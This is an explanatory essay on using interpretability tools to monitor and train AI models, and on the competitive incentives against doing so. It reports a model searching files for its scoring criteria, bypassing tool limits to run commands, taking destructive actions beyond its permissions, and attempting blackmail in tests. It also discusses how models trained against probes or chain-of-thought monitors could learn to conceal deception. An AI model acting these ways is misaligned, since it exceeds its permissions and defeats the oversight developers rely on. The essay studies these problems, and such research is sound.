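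Anthropic and OpenAI both use interpretability tools to monitor their training runs, and Anthropic has reported some diagnoses. No leading developer has reported training its frontier models on the tools' readings. Neel Nanda writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that many people in AI safety call such training "the most forbidden technique", but he thinks researchers should study it anyway.

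### Watching a training run

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company searched reinforcement learning transcripts for problems. Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It used pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for these concepts, then added other features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

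At intervals during post-training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. At this cut-off, each feature would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary transcripts even if nothing was wrong. Many flags are also uninteresting, because a deception feature can activate when the model is only reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and helped remove the harmless ones, and people read the most worrying groups.

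In one of the card's three examples, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, the model couldn't finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run commands directly. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security activated as it did so. A person who read either transcript closely would probably have noticed the same problem, and the card doesn't compare the features with a monitor that reads only the text.

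The remaining example makes a better case for examining the model's internals. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the environment left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution and looks sensible, but while the model was considering it, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model here could teach it to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones, and that this habit might spread to other situations. The feature's activation drew attention to a defect in the training task, which a developer can fix by supplying the missing tool.

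Anthropic chose these examples from many more, and they come from early versions of the model. It doesn't report what fraction of the flags led to anything useful. It says that it sometimes fixed training problems the system had found, and that it never used feature activations "as a direct training signal".

OpenAI's monitoring is meant more for interrupting a model while it is doing something unauthorised. Anthropic's periodic sampling is better suited to finding out what a model is learning from a training run, which matters even if no single episode does any damage.

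### Tracing a fault to its cause

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes pursued a user's goal too aggressively, for instance by destroying things they had no permission to touch. Anthropic looked for the cause in transcripts from training and from its staff's use of the model. It found that directions in the model's activations associated with positive emotions became more active shortly before destructive actions, and that steering the model along them made such actions more likely. Steering along directions for negative emotions, or for a rigorous and systematic character, made destructive actions less likely.

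Anthropic had some success tracing the aggressive behaviour to post-training data that specifically rewarded it. It struggled to attribute the changes to any more general mechanism inside the model, and many of the behaviours were present before post-training. So the tools helped most where the explanation was fairly simple, as when mistranslated data made Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian.

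According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the dangers of the same model, the company then added training environments that tempt the model to do things like give itself extra permissions or delete what is in its way, and that penalise it for doing so. Some start after the model has already misbehaved, which trains it to admit this and avoid making things worse. None of them reward finishing the task, since that could encourage the model to misbehave more discreetly. Anthropic decided to add them after seeing how the model behaved in an internal trial, so this correction relied more on ordinary observation than on interpretability.

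Goodfire thinks better tools would make such diagnoses routine. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had a vague impression that something was off. Goodfire suggests that with good debugging tools they might have traced this impression to a specific change in the model and then to its cause. Goodfire sells interpretability, and nobody ran the experiment, but the example does show that such a tool would be useful when testers already have a suspicion and need a way to follow it up.

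A developer who has found the cause of a fault can still make a superficial repair by training the model on data very similar to the test it failed. Anthropic tries to avoid this by using separate material at each stage. When monitoring or an audit reveals a fault, the company writes a small fixed test that recreates it and tries out repairs on that test. It takes the training data for the repair from different situations. It does not use the monitoring or the audits to develop the repair, so that it can later use them to check the result independently.

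Developing a fix can be slow. Anthropic took several months to develop one for blackmail, which some Claude models had attempted in tests. It has left certain other behaviours alone, such as the model reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative, because it hasn't studied their causes enough to justify a fix.

### When the detector becomes the target

Training on the reading would be faster. The developer adds it to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

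total loss = task loss + λ × d(h)

Here *h* stands for the model's activations, *d* is the score from a detector, such as a probe for deception, and λ sets the score's weight. Training can lower *d(h)* by making the model less deceptive. It can also leave the model deceptive but shift its activations so that the probe no longer detects the deception. The formula rewards both changes equally, so the result depends on which is easier to reach through training.

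When Olah and his co-authors proposed giving models feedback on how they reach an answer, they warned that "if we aren't careful, this may lead to the model fooling us" (quoted in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*). OpenAI has since published evidence that training against a monitor of a model's chain of thought can produce this kind of concealment.

Some invented numbers show how much is at stake. Suppose that a developer could train many candidate models and that 20% of them would be bad. The detector never flags a good model, and it misses 10% of the bad ones. If the developer leaves the detector out of training and discards every model it flags at the end, the share of bad models among those that pass is

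(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that the developer trains against the detector, and that this makes none of the bad models good but raises the miss rate to 90%. The share becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.98 ≈ 18%

which is hardly better than the 20% the developer started with. What makes this worse is that 98% of the candidates now pass, compared with 82% before, so the company would see what looked like a safety improvement.

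Training against the detector is meant to turn some of the bad models into good ones. If the detector misses 90% of bad models, this training would have to fix about 86% of the bad candidates, cutting their share from 20% to about 2.7%, just to match the result of using the detector only at the end.

MacDermott's essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) makes the same argument under the more pessimistic assumption that only 10% of candidates are good. The test passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A developer who keeps trying new training methods until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting a good one. If the developer trains against an easily fooled test instead, the chance probably stays near 10%.

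He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by, without warning, to translate a sentence, and rewards the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. Anyone who sees it can look up the translation, so his winner is no more likely to speak French than the average passer-by.

Selection has limits too. One reader objected that the training methods probably don't succeed or fail independently. If alignment is easy, many of them will work, but if it is hard, perhaps none will, and trying another won't help much. A weak test also adds little. If 1% of candidates are good, and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, about 2% of those that pass will be good. Developers also learn from what passed last time when they choose their next method, which puts some optimization pressure on the test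 even if it never enters the loss.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. It suggests that developers should train on some of these measures and hold others back, and that their choice affects both how well they can measure alignment afterwards and how much retraining costs. This seems more realistic than a strict rule about internals, but a developer needs some evidence about which measures remain informative after training.

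### Hubinger's ladder

Hubinger would call a detector that survived "robust to training". His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* gives the example of a tool indicating that a model cares about gold coins. The developer changes the training objective to reward the model when the tool no longer finds this. If the tool is robust to training, the resulting model doesn't care about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may still care about them without the tool detecting it.

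Hubinger arranged the abilities he thought researchers would need into eight steps, which differ in how much of the model a tool covers and how closely the tool is involved in training. He calls a model deceptive if it understands its training well enough to pretend to cooperate with it.

| What the tool covers | Examining the finished model | Following how training changes it | Training on the tool's output |
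|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parts | 1. What does this part do? | 2. Why did training produce it? | 3. Is the tool still right about this part afterwards? |
| A whole model that isn't deceptive | 4. Is a given property present anywhere? | 5. When and why did it appear? | 6. Can training reliably remove it? |
| A whole model that may be deceptive | 7. (treated together with the next column) | 7. Can the tool detect deception as it develops? | 8. Can training remove the deception? |

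Each step depends on easier ones. Step 3, for example, probably needs step 2, because a researcher who knows why training changed some part of the model can check whether the change made the model clearer or only exploited a flaw in the tool. In 2022 Hubinger described progress on step 3 as essentially nonexistent. Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview mostly belongs to the first two steps, since the company examined particular features and tried to explain particular behaviours.

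At step 6, Hubinger would begin to think that a solution to alignment was "solidly within reach". Step 6 doesn't work on deceptive models, but a developer might use it to keep models from becoming deceptive. If deception requires a model to plan far ahead, for example, training could keep the model's planning short. This would fail if there were some other way for a model to become deceptive, and Hubinger admits that short planning alone might not be enough.

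He expected a deceptive model to be harder to counter than the training process. Training makes many small changes, and researchers might be able to follow each one. A deceptive model could use a strategy that requires no knowledge of how its activations encode its thoughts, such as resolving to behave well until something very unusual happens. He compares this to a person learning to beat a lie detector. He also mentions the opposing argument that training can alter the model's internals directly and uses far more computing power than the model does when it runs.

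Because of the order of the steps, a developer at step 4 or 5 wouldn't know whether to believe its tools. Tools at that level give correct answers only about models that aren't deceptive, and they can't show whether a model is deceptive.

### Methods that might avoid the problem

Supporters of using internals in training point out that the alternatives are also poor. In principle, a developer who knew where a model represented its goals could edit them directly. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this is much harder than finding a direction that becomes active when the model is cheating. Developers will therefore probably have to guide training with what they can detect.

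Nanda adds that some goals may be much easier to specify through internals than through behaviour. For instance, a developer may want a model that does the right thing whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, but in training that model behaves the same as one that does the right thing only when it thinks it is being watched. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations.

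He is most hopeful about methods that influence how a model generalises. Training usually takes the easiest path to a good score. An intervention has to be very robust if the model can only do well on a task by defeating it. If the model can do just as well by learning something harmless, the intervention only has to make the harmful option slightly less attractive. Two methods work roughly this way.

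Persona vectors, which Anthropic published in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers need only a description of a trait in ordinary language, and software does the rest. It collects one set of activations in which the model shows the trait and one in which it doesn't, then subtracts the averages:

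v = average(*h* with the trait) − average(*h* without it)

It does this for each layer and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Subtracting *v* from a finished model's activations suppresses the trait. Less obviously, developers can add *v* while fine-tuning the model on data that might teach it the trait.

Adding the trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Suppose that some useful data also contain a lot of flattery, and that a model would have to move 3 units along the flattery direction to imitate them. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change until they produce those 3 units. If researchers add the 3 units themselves, the model already fits that aspect of the data, so fitting it doesn't require changing the weights in that direction. When the researchers stop adding the 3 units after training, the flattery should disappear.

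The model has no detector score to lower here, so training doesn't directly reward it for fooling a detector. But researchers have to know which trait to worry about, and a vector that mixes flattery with ordinary politeness would affect how the model learns both. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic lists persona vectors among the tools it used to analyse that model.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, does the reverse and removes a direction during training. If *v* has length 1, the researchers replace each activation with

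h′ = h − (h · v) v

which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along *v*. With activations of (3, 4) and *v* equal to (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). The model then has to learn the task without using that concept. One purpose is to stop a model that learns a narrow bad habit from becoming bad in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Nanda, who worked on the method, summarises the result as "this seems to somewhat work", which is encouraging but not something to build a safety case on.

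### Internal features as rewards

Goodfire went further and used the readings in the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to train Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to make up fewer facts. Checking facts is expensive because another model has to search the web for every claim, so they ran the checks once, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and trained probes to predict its verdicts.

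The questions came from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as law, biology and history. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe objects to a claim, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable passage. Two further probes then judge the passage, one for retractions and one for corrections. During reinforcement learning, the reward was

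reward = readability × relevance × probe score

with an untrained copy of Gemma judging the readability and relevance of the passage. Because the terms are multiplied, a passage that pleased the probe but made no sense would earn little. The researchers also steered the model towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, since it might otherwise have retracted everything, which is easier.

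The trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original with help from the probes but only 10% fewer without it, so most of the reduction doesn't come from the model having learned to be more accurate. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it contributed 35 percentage points, apparently by making the model more careful in the rest of the answer. The corrections themselves contributed the other 13. The version that achieved the 58% reduction also generated 32 possible corrections each time and used the probes to choose among them. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and corrections made around 31% fewer false claims, so a developer could get about half of the benefit without training on the probes.

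The savings are clearer. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini as the judge for the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800, or 90 times less. But the monitoring caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, the model properly corrected 22% and retracted 36%.

The researchers looked for signs that the model had cheated. It made about as many claims as before, 63.4 per answer compared with 63.6, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. In blind comparisons, Gemini picked its answers over the original model's 50.9% of the time. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The training labels and the final results came from the same kind of automated checking, so an error common to both could go unnoticed, although the researchers also checked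 by hand.

Prasad and colleagues' most important safeguard was to run the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the trained model's output, rather than on the trained model itself. The trained model could increase its reward only by writing something different, so it had no direct incentive to rearrange its own activations. After training, the researchers ran the reward probes on the trained model, and they chose corrections just as well as before. This is a small piece of evidence that such a tool can still work after being used in training, but it comes from a single training run, and the researchers say that more training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

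The same safeguard makes the method much less useful against hidden aims. A frozen copy can judge whether a claim about history is false as well as the original could, because that depends on the text. But whether a model is trying to deceive its user depends on what is happening inside that model, and a frozen copy that reads a convincing lie may represent only what the lie suggests. To reward honest motives, a developer would have to read the trained model's own activations, which brings back the original problem. A commenter on Nanda's essay notes that developers have long used reward models much like a probe on a language model's last layer, without obvious harm to interpretability. That is reassuring about Goodfire's design, but much less so about a deception probe on the model in training.

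*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* finds encouragement in compassion and some other human social instincts. It treats them as a natural version of this kind of training, because they respond to what a person is thinking as well as to what the person does. But it also notes that human instincts that look reliably kind in theory often aren't in practice, and it concludes only that the approach is "not-obviously-doomed".

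### The case for keeping the detector out

One critic who replied to Nanda described the developer as having a series of fallbacks. If training on behaviour has taught a model to look good, the developer can still read its chain of thought. If the chain of thought has become unreliable, the developer can look at the activations. If the developer has trained on the activations as well, no fallback remains, and a good reading might only mean that the model has learned to produce good readings.

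Nanda replied that interpretability is a set of tools, and training against one may not break the others. After training against a simple probe, a more complicated probe or an activation oracle may still work, and a developer may be able to train a new probe on the finished model. He is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so. The model then has to evade a series of probes, and the easiest way to evade them all is to stop representing the concept in any form a probe can find. He suspects that retraining the probe would also make the method more effective at its immediate job, so developers would be tempted to do it.

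Nobody in the exchange claimed to know how large these effects are. One critic guessed that putting the probe's score into the reward would damage other probes more than directly calculating how each weight affects the score would, because the model would learn a more general way to avoid detection. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than guess. A straightforward experiment would be to train against one of several detectors and measure how much worse the others become at catching whatever misbehaviour remains.

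The critics also worry that if a technique seems to stop reward hacking, a developer may assume that it hides nothing until somebody proves otherwise, and by then the company may be using it to train every model. Nanda thought outsiders could test this fairly easily, but added that they would also have to show that the tools the technique damaged were worth having. In February 2026 he wasn't convinced that they were. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considered interpretability's role in system cards experimental. His argument is weaker now that Anthropic describes interpretability as an important part of its assessments, because a company that relies more on its detectors loses more if training spoils them.

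Developers have already faced a similar choice about the chain of thought. A monitor that reads it is useful only as long as the model has no reason to tailor its reasoning to the monitor. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still avoided training on the model's reasoning. The risk report on Mythos Preview extends the rule to activations. Anthropic doesn't train against monitors that read either the chain of thought or activations.

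The report also discloses two exceptions, both involving the chain of thought. Some early training data came from older models and was selected partly by filters that could see those models' reasoning. More seriously, a technical error let the software that calculates rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office work, a few scientific environments, and tasks in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made, but thinks it may have influenced the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

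So a company can accidentally break this rule, and do so across several models. This is less likely with activations, because a developer has to build a way for rewards to depend on them. Nanda calls building this "a massive pain" in the software that leading developers use, while a commenter estimated that it would take at most a few days of work.

### Is this a failure of adoption?

If Nanda is right about the software, inconvenience may explain some of the restraint. Anthropic has stated and explained its policy. For other companies, the absence of reports could mean that they have decided against the technique, have not yet tried it, or use it without saying so.

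Not training a frontier model against a detector of deception or hidden aims looks like good judgement, whatever the developer's motive. No one has shown that such a detector keeps working when a model is trained against it, and in the example above, this training had to repair about 86% of the bad models for the developer to break even. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* makes the related point that training against a detector is more useful the more robust the detector is. That is a reason to test how robust detectors are on smaller models, where a mistake would do little harm.

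Some uses of internals call for less caution. Preventing a model from picking up flattery, or using a frozen copy to reward it for factual accuracy, puts much less pressure on a developer's ability to detect deception. Nanda would also worry less about training a model to write tidier code. Monitoring activations during training puts hardly any pressure on the detector, so a developer that doesn't do this can't defend the omission as restraint, and "failure of adoption" would be a fair description of it.

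A developer that holds the detector back must be willing to discard models that fail it. If 20% of candidates are bad, the developer would need about 1.2 attempts on average to get one that passes. In MacDermott's example, where 90% are bad, it would need 5.6. A company can often keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages for each attempt. Even so, after a fourth failure it would be very tempted to train against the detector.

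## Competition, delay and exposure: the incentives against adoption

A developer that discards a model because it failed a check loses time, which its rivals can use to catch up. Such losses are part of what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, which is everything a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. The entry *Alignment Tax* on the forum LessWrong counts money, extra developer time and compute, and lost performance.

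The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, for instance by making existing algorithms easier to align. The probes in deployed products show how well reducing the tax can work, since they are so cheap that companies needed little persuading to use them.

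Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, proposed two tests for whether developers could realistically use a safety method. A method is "training competitive" if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing all of that lead. It is "performance competitive" if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger included these tests alongside his questions about alignment because a perfectly safe proposal that nobody can realistically use is no better than doing nothing.

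The first test allows some delay. A company that is three months ahead can take a month for safety work and still be ahead, but one that is level with its rivals would fall behind. Inspecting a finished model passes the second test almost automatically, because the product stays the same. A more readable architecture changes the product, so it has to pass both tests.

### What the tax consists of

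Interpretability methods vary widely in how much compute they need. A probe on a live product needs almost none, but translating activations into sentences takes so much that auditors can do it only for selected passages.

Specialist staff may be harder to get than compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) worked out by hand how small models did three programming tasks. Each task took roughly one researcher-day, even though they had built the models to be easy to understand and had chosen tasks that looked simple. At that rate, 1,000 such tasks would take one person about four working years, and a leading developer's model can do far more than 1,000 things. Automation could reduce this work a lot, but somebody would still have to check that the automated explanations were right.

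Interpretability work also takes time before a release. Anthropic warned in its roadmap that this work might not be finished in time for a new model. Other safety assessments compete for time too. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company extended the maximum gap between comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024. It had found that the shorter gap forced its teams to prioritise doing evaluations frequently.

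A check takes far more time if models often fail it. Suppose that a company has a lead of 90 days, and that each round of retraining and checking takes 15 days. If one model in *n* passes, the company needs *n* rounds on average:

every model passes: 1 × 15 = 15 days

one in three passes: 3 × 15 = 45 days

one in ten passes: 10 × 15 = 150 days

In the second case the company has used half its lead, and in the third it has fallen two months behind. Hubinger makes the same point about a proposal in which people repeatedly inspect a model during training. If training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass, the method isn't training competitive, even if each inspection takes few resources.

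### The price of a readable architecture

The remaining drawback is lower performance, and work by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI gives an idea of how large the loss can be. In an ordinary "dense" network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to work out what any of them does. The researchers trained language models in which nearly all of these connections were missing. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

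They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed parts of the model until they had the smallest "circuit" that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another responds differently to single and double ones. A later part of the model finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. When the researchers deleted only the few parts that made up a circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

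Researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Developers would like to have results like this for their own products.

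However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held at larger sizes, a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. It is also still hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Better software could recover some of the efficiency, but the researchers think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A company that sold one would fail both of Hubinger's tests.

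They therefore suggest ways to learn from sparse models without selling them. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in stronger models. Another is to train a sparse model on a narrow subject, such as deception, alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The dense model would remain the product, so customers wouldn't notice any loss of performance. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also mentions looking for more efficient ways to train readable models, which might be easier to put into production.

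*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can individually explain a substantial share of the weights that remain in a sparse model. This makes sparse models more useful to study, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running them.

### The pull towards unwritten reasoning

Competition may also make developers choose architectures that are harder to read than today's. A standard language model passes its calculations through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more steps than those layers allow, the model has to write something down and continue from the text. This is part of why a monitor can learn so much from its chain of thought. A "latent reasoning" model feeds its activations back in as input, so it can continue a long calculation without writing anything.

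Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this, roughly the longest chain of calculation that a system can do without going through readable text. In a standard model, this is the depth of a single pass, no matter how much the model writes. In a latent reasoning model it is

depth of one pass × number of unwritten steps

A model with 100 layers that takes 1,000 unwritten steps would have the equivalent of 100,000 layers in a row, compared with 100 for a standard model. A "looped" model, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, falls in between. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, when the architecture is still easy to change.

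Latent reasoning models attract developers mainly because they are efficient. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, attribute much of the research interest in these models to their lower running cost, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) predicts that developers will explicitly optimise future models to calculate without writing out the steps. These claims about incentives are based mostly on small research models.

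There is less evidence about what leading developers have done. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model uses latent reasoning. They also cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed. Astra's written reasoning is much less informative to a monitor. Redwood Research considers the cause of this decline unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture. Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible.

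Models can become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, even if their architecture stays the same. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes the leading developers. Until interpretability can offer similar insight, at least, its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises them to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal". That condition doesn't hold if latent reasoning gives a company a cheaper or more capable product, and the brief doesn't settle how much performance the company should then give up.

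OpenAI measured one such drawback and found it fairly small. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared larger models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason for longer. The smaller models could be much easier to monitor at nearly the same level of ability, but they used more compute to produce each answer. OpenAI called this a "monitorability tax" and wrote that developers might have to accept it as their models became more capable. The comparison didn't consider how long users would wait, which matters in a commercial product.

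When models reason without writing it down, developers have more reason to read activations, because the text shows them less. But *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the paper version of Redwood's proposal, expects interpretability to be harder on these models too, since they may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. There is some evidence that simple tools can still work. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe detected misaligned reasoning in a small latent reasoning model with a backdoor, although the model's output looked fine.

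### A game with two developers

An invented example shows how two developers could both skip a check that both would benefit from. They share a market worth 10, and each gets 5 if they behave the same way. If only one runs an interpretability check before release, the other launches sooner and takes 7, leaving 3. The check costs 1. Each developer that skips it adds 2 to each company's expected accident costs, because a serious accident would hurt the whole industry.

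If both check, each gets

5 − 1 = 4

If only one skips, that developer gets 7 − 2 = 5, while its careful rival gets

3 − 1 − 2 = 0

If both skip, each gets

5 − 2 − 2 = 1

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A skips** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B checks, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by checking. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by checking. Either way, A gets 1 more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

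Neither company has to be reckless for this to happen. A developer takes account of the 2 that its own accidents cost it, but not the 2 that they cost its rival. In general, skipping pays if

*s* + *c* > *a* + *p*

where *s* is the market share a developer gains by skipping, *c* is the cost of the check, *a* is what the developer itself loses from the accidents it causes, and *p* is any penalty for skipping. Here *s* is 2, *c* is 1, *a* is 2 and *p* is 0, so the left side is larger by 1.

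One remedy is a better tool. If the check lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 and doesn't delay the launch, the developer loses no market share and the left side is only 0.1. If its rival checks, the developer gets 4.9 by checking and 3 by skipping. If its rival skips, it gets 2.9 by checking and 1 by skipping. Checking is better in both cases.

Both changes matter, because if the check costs 0.1 but still delays the launch, the left side is 2.1 and the developer does slightly better by skipping the check. Cutting an audit's compute bill therefore won't increase adoption much if the audit still takes two weeks. Most probes on live products don't cause this delay, because they run while the product is already being sold.

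The other remedy is a penalty for skipping the check. Any penalty *p* above 1 is enough, even if the tool doesn't improve. With a penalty of 1.5, checking is better for a developer whether or not its rival checks. If the rival checks, the developer gets 4 by checking and 3.5 by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets 0 by checking and −0.5 by skipping. A regulator, an insurer or customers could impose the penalty, as long as they can tell whether the developer actually did the check.

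The game counts only the harm that accidents do to the two companies and leaves out the harm to everyone else. It also assumes that the check prevents every accident. If the check prevented only half, it would save the developer 1 instead of 2, and only a penalty above 2 would change the result. It is therefore harder to get developers to adopt weak tools, even at the same price.

It also has only one round, while real developers release models repeatedly. Suppose each company checks until the other skips, then stops for good. A company that skips gains 1 on that launch but loses 3 on every later one, because it gets 1 instead of 4. Checking is better if the company values each launch more than a quarter as much as the one before.

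But this works only if each company can see what the other does. A company can easily see that a competitor has launched a model, but it is much harder to see how carefully the competitor inspected it. Davies and Bearman describe a similar problem with models' written reasoning. They think most leading developers consider it important to keep this reasoning monitorable, but each may hesitate to make the sacrifices this requires without some assurance that its competitors will too. They offer this as an argument for disclosure, and don't document a case in which a developer refused for that reason.

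### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from Anthropic, which said that other developers' behaviour was a reason to change its policy. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and says the change was "driven by a collective action problem".

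Anthropic reasoned that the total risk depends on what several companies do. If one paused to add safeguards while the others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier, so the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

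Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays depends on its competitors. The policy applies to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

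The second commitment resembles the strategy in the repeated game, where each company is careful as long as the other is. It also has the same weakness, since Anthropic says it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. If a close competitor has weak safeguards, neither commitment requires a delay.

If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to do so, but it does not promise to delay in this case. An interpretability tool could spread this way, provided the first company to adopt it shared enough evidence that it worked.

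This episode is evidence about safety commitments in general, and only indirectly about interpretability. Anthropic's own plans included alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate interpretability, which it expected to carry out regardless of what competitors did, though it later retired the roadmap goal that set a date for this work. The change affects what happens after a bad result, because a company that will delay a launch only under certain competitive conditions has less room to act on what its tools find.

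Anthropic is explaining its own decision, which gave it more freedom, and a company that simply wanted to drop an inconvenient promise might have said the same thing. However, elsewhere in the policy Anthropic publicly admits that work on reducing risk can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

### Findings that create obligations

Companies would have some reasons not to look inside their models even without competitors. If an audit suggests that a model has a hidden aim, the company has to decide what to do about it, and there is now a record that it knew. If the company releases the model and it does serious harm, a court or regulator could ask for that record, which wouldn't exist if the company had never looked.

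This argument rests on incentives, not on documented reasons why any developer has avoided an audit. But a court might consider it negligent not to look for a foreseeable danger, especially once competitors routinely do so, and a record of careful checks could help a company defend itself. The incentive to avoid a tool is probably strongest while few developers use it, because those that don't are then hard to accuse of falling below the usual standard.

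Developers' publications give only limited support to the argument that legal concerns discourage investigation. Anthropic allows itself to redact its public risk reports for reasons including legal obligations and trade secrets. Outside reviewers get a fuller version, though Anthropic may still withhold some material to protect its legal rights, which it expects to do rarely. This shows that legal concerns can affect what a company discloses, but not that they stop it from investigating. Anthropic has also published findings that made its own models look worse, as after the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

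A duty to act could also affect how people interpret a result. If a company has promised to delay a release when its auditors find deception, everyone waiting for the release has a reason to hope that an ambiguous result means something else. This is more of a problem with a feature that somebody has labelled "deception" than with a behavioural test that a model either passes or fails. It is also hard to choose a sensible threshold in advance for a tool that nobody has used much.

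### The risk of letting outsiders in

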